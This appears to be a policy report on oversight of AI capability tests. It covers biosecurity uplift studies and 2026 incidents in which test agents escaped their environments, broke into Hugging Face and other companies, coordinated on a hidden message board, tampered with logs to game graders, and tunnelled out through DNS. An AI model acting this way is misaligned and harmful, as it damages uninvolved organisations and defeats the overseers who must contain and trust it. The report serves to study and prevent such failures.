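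Vetting the volunteers could reduce that risk, but neither the IRB nor the biosafety committee is clearly responsible for asking for it. Hong and colleagues list eligibility rules on age, availability, English, lack of experience and willingness to follow safety rules, but do not list a background check.

### A laboratory that studied its own staff

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear-weapons laboratory, ran a much smaller pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology had three days to insert a plasmid into bacteria and get the bacteria to make proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with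 the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. The totals reported after a second attempt do not add up, so only the first-attempt figures are usable, and with ten people even that difference could easily be due to chance.

The laboratory's own Human Subjects Review Board approved the pilot before anyone enrolled. The laboratory employed both the researchers and the volunteers, and it ran the board that protected the volunteers. All ten volunteers gave written consent, but employees may find it harder than outsiders to turn down a study or complain about it. Using staff affects the science too. McCaslin and colleagues warn that participants from one organisation may be unrepresentative, and that people who know one another may help each other.

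Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among the qualities of a good uplift task. They require that the task use no hazardous materials and that no probable mistake could create any. A task with two harmless substances that become dangerous when mixed does not qualify, even if the protocol never calls for mixing them. The researchers also want someone to watch the participants at all times.

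The Los Alamos standard would have been demanding for the Active Site trial. Volunteers chose from a stock of relevant and irrelevant reagents, and the models they consulted often recommended the wrong ones. A reviewer applying the standard would have had to consider what a confused beginner could make by combining any of the reagents in stock. Hong and colleagues' account of risk mitigation describes the organisms and materials of each task but does not discuss combinations of reagents.

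The AI itself can cause accidents. While designing the pilot, the Los Alamos team let volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The team switched to o1 with text instructions, which seemed to solve the problem. A biosafety committee routinely checks equipment and training, but it has little reason to check a chatbot's advice unless someone tells it that beginners will follow that advice.

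Making a trial more informative can also make it less safe. An easy task cannot reveal uplift, because people without AI succeed at it too, and Romero-Severson and colleagues found their proinsulin task too easy. They suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, incomplete reagents or mislabelled samples. These are sensible ways to get a clearer result, but giving beginners mislabelled samples is a well-known laboratory hazard, so each added obstacle needs its own biosafety review.

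Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal ethics review even for studies without federal funding, where it may not be required. They see it as an important step in establishing the legitimacy of this kind of research. Unlike protecting participants, establishing legitimacy depends on outsiders being able to see that a review took place and who did it.

### Written and digital studies

An IBC has nothing to review in an uplift study that involves no laboratory work, but such studies still raise ethics and security questions. Published accounts differ widely in what they include about who addressed those questions.

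OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. They completed five written tasks covering the stages of a biological attack, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the experts among them had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with access to the model and 0.25 points higher for students with access, but neither difference was statistically significant.

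One contractor, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, wrote the tasks, designed the marking scheme, trained the participants and supplied an expert to grade the answers. Participants consented through what OpenAI calls the "Gryphon Scientific IRB process". OpenAI does not explain whether the review board was Gryphon's own or an outside one that Gryphon had hired. If the board was Gryphon's own, its ethics reviewers were judging a study that their colleagues had designed and would run.

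The security precautions were much tighter than those described for the Active Site trial:

- Every participant was a US citizen or permanent resident, passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement.
- The experts worked under supervision at a secure site, without their phones.
- Each task concerned a different biological agent and process, so nobody could string the answers together into one weapon. This is the same idea as Active Site's separated steps, applied to information.
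- OpenAI kept the number of participants down partly because every repetition of the study exposes more people to dangerous knowledge.

These precautions weakened the measurement. With a sample of 100, the study could detect only very large effects, sessions lasted no more than five hours, and GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools. A security reviewer might have asked for the same trade-offs or different ones. OpenAI says that it and its contractor took these precautions, and names no separate body that approved them. OpenAI also decided for itself what to publish. It printed one sample task and withheld the others and the marking scheme.

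A later study by SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, contains even less evidence of review. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without several leading models. Accuracy was roughly 5% without the models and over 17% with them. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it somewhat overstates the ratio between the two accuracy rates. One exercise, which could take up to 13 hours, dealt with the construction of a novel biological agent.

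An appendix headed "Ethics and Confidentiality" states that participants had to keep personal information out of their notes and not share the test questions. It names no IRB or other reviewing body. The study may still have been reviewed, and a review may not have been required. But most of the people who did the written tasks were hourly-paid, on-site staff, so the concern about employees as participants arises here as it does at Los Alamos, and readers cannot tell who, if anyone, considered it.

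Zhang and colleagues made their own case for publishing. They accept that their results could draw attention to how far AI lowers the barriers to dangerous biology, but they argue that hiding the evidence would slow the response and say they left out any detail that would help someone do harm. The argument is good, but researchers who want to publish have an interest in accepting it. An outside opinion is most useful for findings like this one, in which nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. At Active Site, an advisory board reviewed a far less alarming result before it was published.

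### What the STREAM standard recommends

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM mainly for tests that put questions to a model, and its 28 criteria concern how clearly a developer reports those tests. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who had run them. It advises researchers to submit their plans to an IRB and to set up an expert advisory board to consult while planning and running the study. The same passage warns that laboratory tasks may carry a higher risk of injury but does not mention a biosafety committee.

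The accompanying advice on reporting has a similar gap. Its recommended disclosures include how evaluators chose and designed the task and whether they consulted specialists, but not which bodies approved the study, who sat on them or what they could refuse. A developer could follow the advice closely and still disclose as little about its reviewers as the Scale AI and SecureBio study did.

When details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM proposes that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that party in its report. STREAM was written for model reports, but the same arrangement would help with a trial like Active Site's. If an advisory board held back a finding, a body with no tie to the funders could at least confirm that the danger was real.

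The Active Site trial had both bodies that STREAM recommends. This is weak evidence that the recommendation has wide support, because some of the same people worked on the trial and on STREAM. Luca Righetti, the corresponding author of STREAM, is also a senior author of the trial. Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio are co-authors of STREAM and of the Scale AI study, and Hong and colleagues thank them both for their help. An organiser will find few reviewers who understand uplift studies and have never worked with the people running them.

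## Experiments carried out entirely in software

Organisers of uplift studies usually think of asking an IRB because the studies involve volunteers. A cyber evaluation involves a model, some test computers and a few engineers who start the run, and university committees on hazardous research have little authority over it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into the systems of uninvolved organisations during testing. Neither US research rules nor California's AI law had required anyone outside the two companies to approve those tests beforehand.

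### What the law requires before a test

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. A planned benchmark run involves no such person. Specialists who question a helpful-only model by hand aren't human subjects either, because the researchers are studying the model's answers rather than the specialists. These experiments would need no IRB approval even if they were federally funded. They can still expose private information by accident, as when a model in one of Anthropic's incidents downloaded a real company's user data in bulk. But an IRB judges what researchers propose to do, and nobody had proposed downloading that data.

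A cyberattack test involves no organism for an IBC to review, and it is not life science research, so an IRE would not review it either. None of the three committees is responsible for checking whether a test could damage other people's computers.

Laws written for AI developers do apply to these companies, but the main duties they impose concern the model or its release. They do not require approval of individual experiments.

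| Rules | Before an experiment in software | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| US human-subjects rules | Nothing, if no person is a subject | Nothing |
| US biosafety guidelines | Nothing, if there is no biological material | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | A published risk framework, and periodic summaries to the state of risks from internal use | A public report that summarises risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played |
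| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notice to the European Commission that a model is above a size threshold, and a safety framework | A report to the Commission's AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the California law, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using a model internally, including the risk that it circumvents oversight. They send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, so an experiment can start and finish between two summaries. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion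 in property damage, from one incident, and a developer could reasonably conclude that a routine benchmark run falls far below that threshold.

A developer must publish the report only when it deploys a model. The law does not count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deployment, so a company can give a helpful-only version to an outside tester without publishing the report.

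Unlike the American rules, the EU AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. Its code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The code calls for elicitation that matches what a realistic attacker could achieve. European law therefore pushes developers towards more thorough experiments but does not add a review of the plan by someone outside the company.

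The code lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that its signatories must assess. Its security measures mainly protect a model's weights from theft, including by the model itself, which is a different problem from a model attacking another company's servers without copying its weights out. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a prototype that its developer never intends to sell. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions, yet it also directs developers of the largest models to address risks that arise during development.

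### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. In July 2026 OpenAI was using it to measure the underlying cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it did not intend to release. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models ran with reduced refusals of cyber requests and without the classifiers it uses in its products.

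The technical report that OpenAI published in August dates the warning signs back to the spring:

- On 8 May, during training, an agent whose task depended on files it could not reach tried to gain internet access and failed.
- On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Over the following days such notes grew into an unsanctioned message board.
- On 26 May agents obtained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. At about that time an internal team noticed both the message board activity and the disallowed access.
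- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the July problem did not know how significant the message board was, although colleagues had seen agents using it in May. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

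Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with this benchmark and a related one. Agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

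Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help. By the time it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but still did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. OpenAI connected them to the break-in and told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the first command ran on Hugging Face's servers. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

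### A reportable incident?

Lawyers and officials have not agreed on whether California law required OpenAI to report any of this. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds it recognises require actual harm, such as a death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

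ExploitGym measures hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. OpenAI found that agents had tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but saw little evidence that they were trying to mislead human reviewers rather than automated graders. A lawyer could argue either way about whether fooling a company's grading software counts as deceiving the company.

LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether California law required the incident to be reported, and notes that laws in New York and Illinois define such incidents identically. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, however, cites Politico in reporting that the incident fell outside the rules. A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to require AI companies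 to report every cybersecurity incident. The public would have learned little even from a mandatory report, since the law keeps such reports out of public records and provides only for anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would fill part of the gap, but monitoring starts only after a company has decided to run the experiment.

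### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which one of its Claude models could have reached the internet. Six of the runs led to break-ins at three organisations. Irregular, a contractor that builds cyber tests, supplied the environments for all six.

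The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew it was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point because, by Anthropic's account, the models had not "escaped" from anything. The models had their usual safety training, unlike helpful-only versions, and lacked only the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for customers.

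In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. In the last run, an internal research model could not reach its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.

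Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident to the original three. It says its first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in an environment that Irregular had also built. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which an automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found no other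 case as serious as the four. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic was relying on its own model to recognise misconduct by its own models.

### Five questions for a security reviewer

Suppose a security reviewer had received the plans for these tests in advance. The incidents suggest what that person would have needed to ask:

- Who verifies that the test environment is isolated, and how?
- Who outside the experiment could be harmed if it is not?
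- Who watches the runs while they are going on?
- What event halts a run, and who can order the halt?
- Who finds and notifies any victims, and how soon?

A reviewer can look for the answers by reading the plan, inspecting the equipment or having someone monitor the runs continuously. University committees do much of their work on paper, and they could answer some of these questions that way. A reader of Anthropic's prompts would have seen that they set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Checking whether the fictional company's name belonged to a real website would have taken a minute. In OpenAI's case, the creators of ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. A reviewer who knew this could have asked what a model was supposed to do when it could not solve a task. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that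 agents discussed on the message board.

A reviewer who read the plan could also have asked which safeguards had to be removed for the measurement. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and software setup of its commercial products. A company measuring how well a model can hack has good reason to remove its refusals, but less obvious reason to remove instructions to stay within the exercise. Restoring those instructions might lower the scores, and the company would have to check. AISI's agents acted against real people in the same month, but AISI had at least known that its test was connected to the internet, so a reviewer of its plan could have debated whether the realism was worth the risk.

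A paper review of the isolation would have failed in both cases, because the documents would have described the models as having no internet access. In Anthropic's case, an inspection would very probably have caught the error, because someone at a machine inside the test environment could have tried to open an outside website. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet paths before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem, and that both companies had opportunities to prevent it. When a contractor builds the environment and a developer supplies the model, each can assume that the other has checked, so a reviewer would need one named person to answer for the result.

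OpenAI's environment is a harder case because the company had tested and validated it, and the models got out through flaws that nobody had known about. An inspector would probably have passed it before the first run. By 5 July, however, OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and it restarted the evaluations two days later. A reviewer who had the power to stop the restart and also knew about the May observations would have had the best chance to prevent the break-in. A single approval at the start would not have given a reviewer that chance.

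Inspecting the records afterwards works badly when incidents are this rare. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had roughly a 4% chance of including even one of the six, and an even chance would have required more than 15,000. A targeted search works better, but Anthropic's first one still missed an incident.

Continuous monitoring only helps if it covers the risky runs. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not use it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate knowing what to look for. Anthropic found in an equivalent test that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's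 repeated claim that the environment was simulated as true. A different set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably. A reviewer should therefore ask for monitoring of what the model does on the network as well as what it writes.

Detection is also of little use without a rule for stopping. On 27 June OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert and people investigated it, but they let the run continue. If the plan had required, for instance, that any unapproved internet access end the run, the decision would not have been left to whoever was on call. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on who can pause an evaluation and when.

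A reviewer can require the written plan to name a contact person and set a deadline for notifying victims. However, a deadline that runs from discovery, like the 15 days in SB 53, does not help a victim while nobody is looking for incidents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic began contacting victims three days after identifying the first incidents, but the organisation that Opus 4.6 attacked in January could not have heard from Anthropic before August. SB 53 also directs reports to public authorities and does not require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered.

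### Engineering failures or misbehaving models

AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* endorses the security researcher Dan Guido's description of the OpenAI incident as "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". On this reading, the models did what a hacking test is designed to elicit, and the fault lies with the people who disabled the safeguards and relied on a barrier that did not hold. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic similarly described its own cases in July as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between a model's conduct and what its developers intend.

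Anthropic later changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clues that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it had been reckless. The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had first presented as encouraging, may also have been luck, because that model kept going in most reruns.

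OpenAI's investigation also points to the models' behaviour. During training, some agents had received rewards for solutions they reached by cheating or by probing systems outside the task, and both behaviours became more common as training went on.

Both explanations can be true. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, and OpenAI lists failures of both kinds. If the problem is engineering, a reviewer needs proof that the environment is sealed. If it is behaviour, the reviewer also needs evidence about the particular model, and new evidence for each new model. In Anthropic's simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

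Isolation has to come first in deciding whether to run a test, because capability elicitation deliberately removes many of the safeguards on a model's behaviour. But how much isolation is enough depends on how the model behaves. An environment that contains a model that gives up after an hour may not contain one that spends days looking for a way out, and OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent.

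### Outside assessment after the event

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts. The investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack.

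Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. The difference matters to a reviewer because sealing off the answer key would not have removed the motive to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for their experiments. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The agreed scope restricted the review more. According to Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the work for Redwood, it excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also set the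 period under study, which began on 26 June and so left out what its staff had seen in May. Nearly all the transcripts the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Outsiders therefore examined the models' conduct in detail, but OpenAI's account is the only source on the decisions to keep the tests running on 27 June and to restart them on 7 July.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

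Both investigations depended on an invitation. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware that they might discourage companies from letting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

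## Review bodies inside AI companies

Only people who worked for OpenAI could have questioned its July tests beforehand. Large AI companies have two kinds of internal body that might question such tests. Ethics committees review studies with human participants before the studies start. Safety and security bodies review models, and until autumn 2026 they mostly judged finished test results when a company was deciding on a release. An experiment with no human participants and no planned release can go ahead without review by either body.

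### Ethics committees

Microsoft Research set up its Ethics Review Program in 2013, and Google DeepMind set up its Institutional Review Committee in 2019. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) traces such bodies to a common complaint that American IRBs focus more on procedure than on ethical questions.

McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, wants researchers to submit their plans to an independent group before they collect any data. The group should include scientists, community representatives and people who know research ethics. No member should belong to the research team or stand to gain financially from the outcome. An employee who owns shares in the company might fail the financial test whenever a study bears on a product. McKee does not give the membership, reporting line or power to stop a study of either company's existing committee, so the committees' strength is unclear.

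McKee also asks researchers to publish the name of the reviewing body, its decision and the protocol's identifier, which would let an outsider trace a review. McKee had a language model read the papers from two large AI conferences. Of those that collected data from people, about 26% reported independent ethics review, with 54% at one conference and 10% at the other. Some of the remaining studies may have had an unreported review.

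Company studies also raise problems that university committees see less often. McKee warns that participants who have signed a confidentiality agreement may be afraid to report a risk, even if the agreement allows it. OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats required such agreements for sensible security reasons. An ethics reviewer and a security reviewer could therefore want opposite changes to the agreement.

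### Safety bodies and their power to refuse

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that approved the release of models above a certain level of capability, starting with GPT-4. By design, the board did not review experiments. OpenAI explained that the board focused on deployment, not on earlier decisions such as whether to train a model.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Peters reports in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the committee has had authority to delay a launch since 2024. Its members at that time were Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Company leaders brief the committee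 on safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee would probably depend on those leaders to learn of a dangerous experiment.

The framework's thresholds also make late review more likely. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment if a model reaches "High" capability, but requires them during development only if it reaches "Critical". OpenAI first rated a model "Critical" on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* gave Astra that rating for cybersecurity. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had reported in August.

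OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a second document that covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for their views, but does not have to. The company promises to publish evaluation results and a log of material changes to the framework, but not an account of how the Safety Advisory Group reached its advice.

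Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy made a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive jointly responsible for deciding whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, was also the company's chief science officer. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework listed several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that could approve the company's response once a model reached an alert threshold. Companies revise these policies often, so titles and powers may have changed since.

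| Body | Members and reporting line | Power to stop | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committees at Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind | Not described by McKee | Not described by McKee | Before data collection, if they follow McKee's standard |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders, who advise OpenAI's leadership | None of its own under the framework | Mainly before release |
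| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Members of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Can delay a launch | After briefings on major releases |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | A senior executive, who informs the board | Decides jointly with the chief executive | After capability tests |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 framework) | Internal councils at Google and Google DeepMind | Approve the response plan | After a model reaches an alert threshold |

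Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, searched the public disclosures of all three companies and found no named person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026). One named role could approve a model's temporary use before an audit had finished, but the researchers found no one named who could withdraw that approval. The companies may well have such people, and employees presumably know whom to call to stop a test, but outsiders cannot tell whether that person reports to the head of the project.

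The same policies lead companies to run hazardous experiments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, as one of their shared features, an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. A company that follows its own policy therefore has to try hard to elicit hazardous capabilities from its models, and the bodies in the table mostly see the results.

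### The worst-case study of 2025

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is the best-documented example of how internal review worked in practice. The training put no volunteers at risk, so there was nobody for an ethics committee to protect. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged the results after the training.

OpenAI also consulted outside reviewers. According to its model card for gpt-oss, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent.

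OpenAI had asked these reviewers to check the method, and their advice led to changes. For instance, the team added training data on fixing faulty laboratory protocols and switched to a newer version of a virology test. These changes improved the measurement, but the extra data may also have moved the model slightly closer to the ability that made the study hazardous. The reviewers had no veto, and OpenAI chose which advice to take. Much of the training had already happened by the time they had a draft to read. The published accounts describe review of the method and results but no approval before training began.

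OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could hardly have required a review before Wallace and colleagues began their study. Its requirements depend on a model's capabilities, and nobody could know the fine-tuned model's capabilities until the team had trained it. The US policy on high-risk life-science research avoids this problem by covering work that "seeks" a dangerous result as well as work that achieves one. A similar rule inside OpenAI would have applied to the study when it was proposed, because the team set out to make the model as dangerous as they could.

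A reviewer at that stage could have asked who would have access to the fine-tuned model, how long OpenAI would keep it, and whether the biology and cyber training both needed to be so extensive. Access matters because, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out, a malicious employee could use an unrestricted model to carry out a large cyberattack. The lack of such a review probably did little harm here, since the fine-tuned model stayed below "High". Training a model as strong as Astra in the same way would be much riskier.

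### Pauses and the September escape

OpenAI began tightening its controls on research after the Hugging Face break-in. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a warning of a critical security breach is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

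The new controls soon failed in part. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to look up information using only a stored copy of the web. It discovered that the system that translates internet names into addresses could reach the outside world, and used that system to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

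Monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it ought to stop. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the check began.

OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added blocks at two independent layers. In June, on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue. By September the company had written down the conditions its safety depended on, which made it much harder to argue for continuing when one of them failed.

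After July, OpenAI reduced the connections from its research systems but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. It set its own AI agents to attack the remaining services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI cut off live internet access when training resumed. A reviewer assessing the isolation on paper in August would have approved it with these weaknesses in place.

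### Safety cases and the halt system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe under stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, describes it as an argument about whether a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, applies the idea earlier, during training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

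OpenAI's training safety guidelines give reviewers more power than the Safety Advisory Group has. Under the procedure described in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a member of another team looks for flaws in the training team's case, writes a dissent and separately estimates the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors must have enough access to check them. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, the company must start its plan for pausing every run that relies on it.

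The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the vetoes but objects that they are all held at one level of management, and would also give them to the board and technical staff. Any veto also gives a company more reason to fill the post with someone agreeable, and it could end up with a head of safety who has the power to stop a run but never sees a reason to. The written dissent partly guards against this, since a leader who approves a run over a colleague's detailed objection does so on the record.

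In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still authorised. If someone withdraws the authorisation, output stops within 35 seconds. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier authorisations. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. The off switch does not depend on the code researchers write for each experiment, so they cannot forget to include it.

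Control Room also comes closest to advance approval of individual experiments. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including an evaluation, must link to an approved safety case. A repeat of the ExploitGym test would presumably need one. The protection this gives depends on how broad a safety case can be. If one document covers a whole family of tests, a researcher could add a far more hazardous test to an approved family without anyone assessing that test.

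Fine-tuning like that of gpt-oss would fit the September guidelines less well. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but on an open-weight model that might not count as frontier. The guidelines also expect a training team to make its model better aligned, monitor it and contain it. Malicious fine-tuning deliberately makes a model less aligned, so its safety case would rest on monitoring and containment alone, which don't settle whether the model should acquire the hazardous capability or who may read how it did so.

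### From research to staff use

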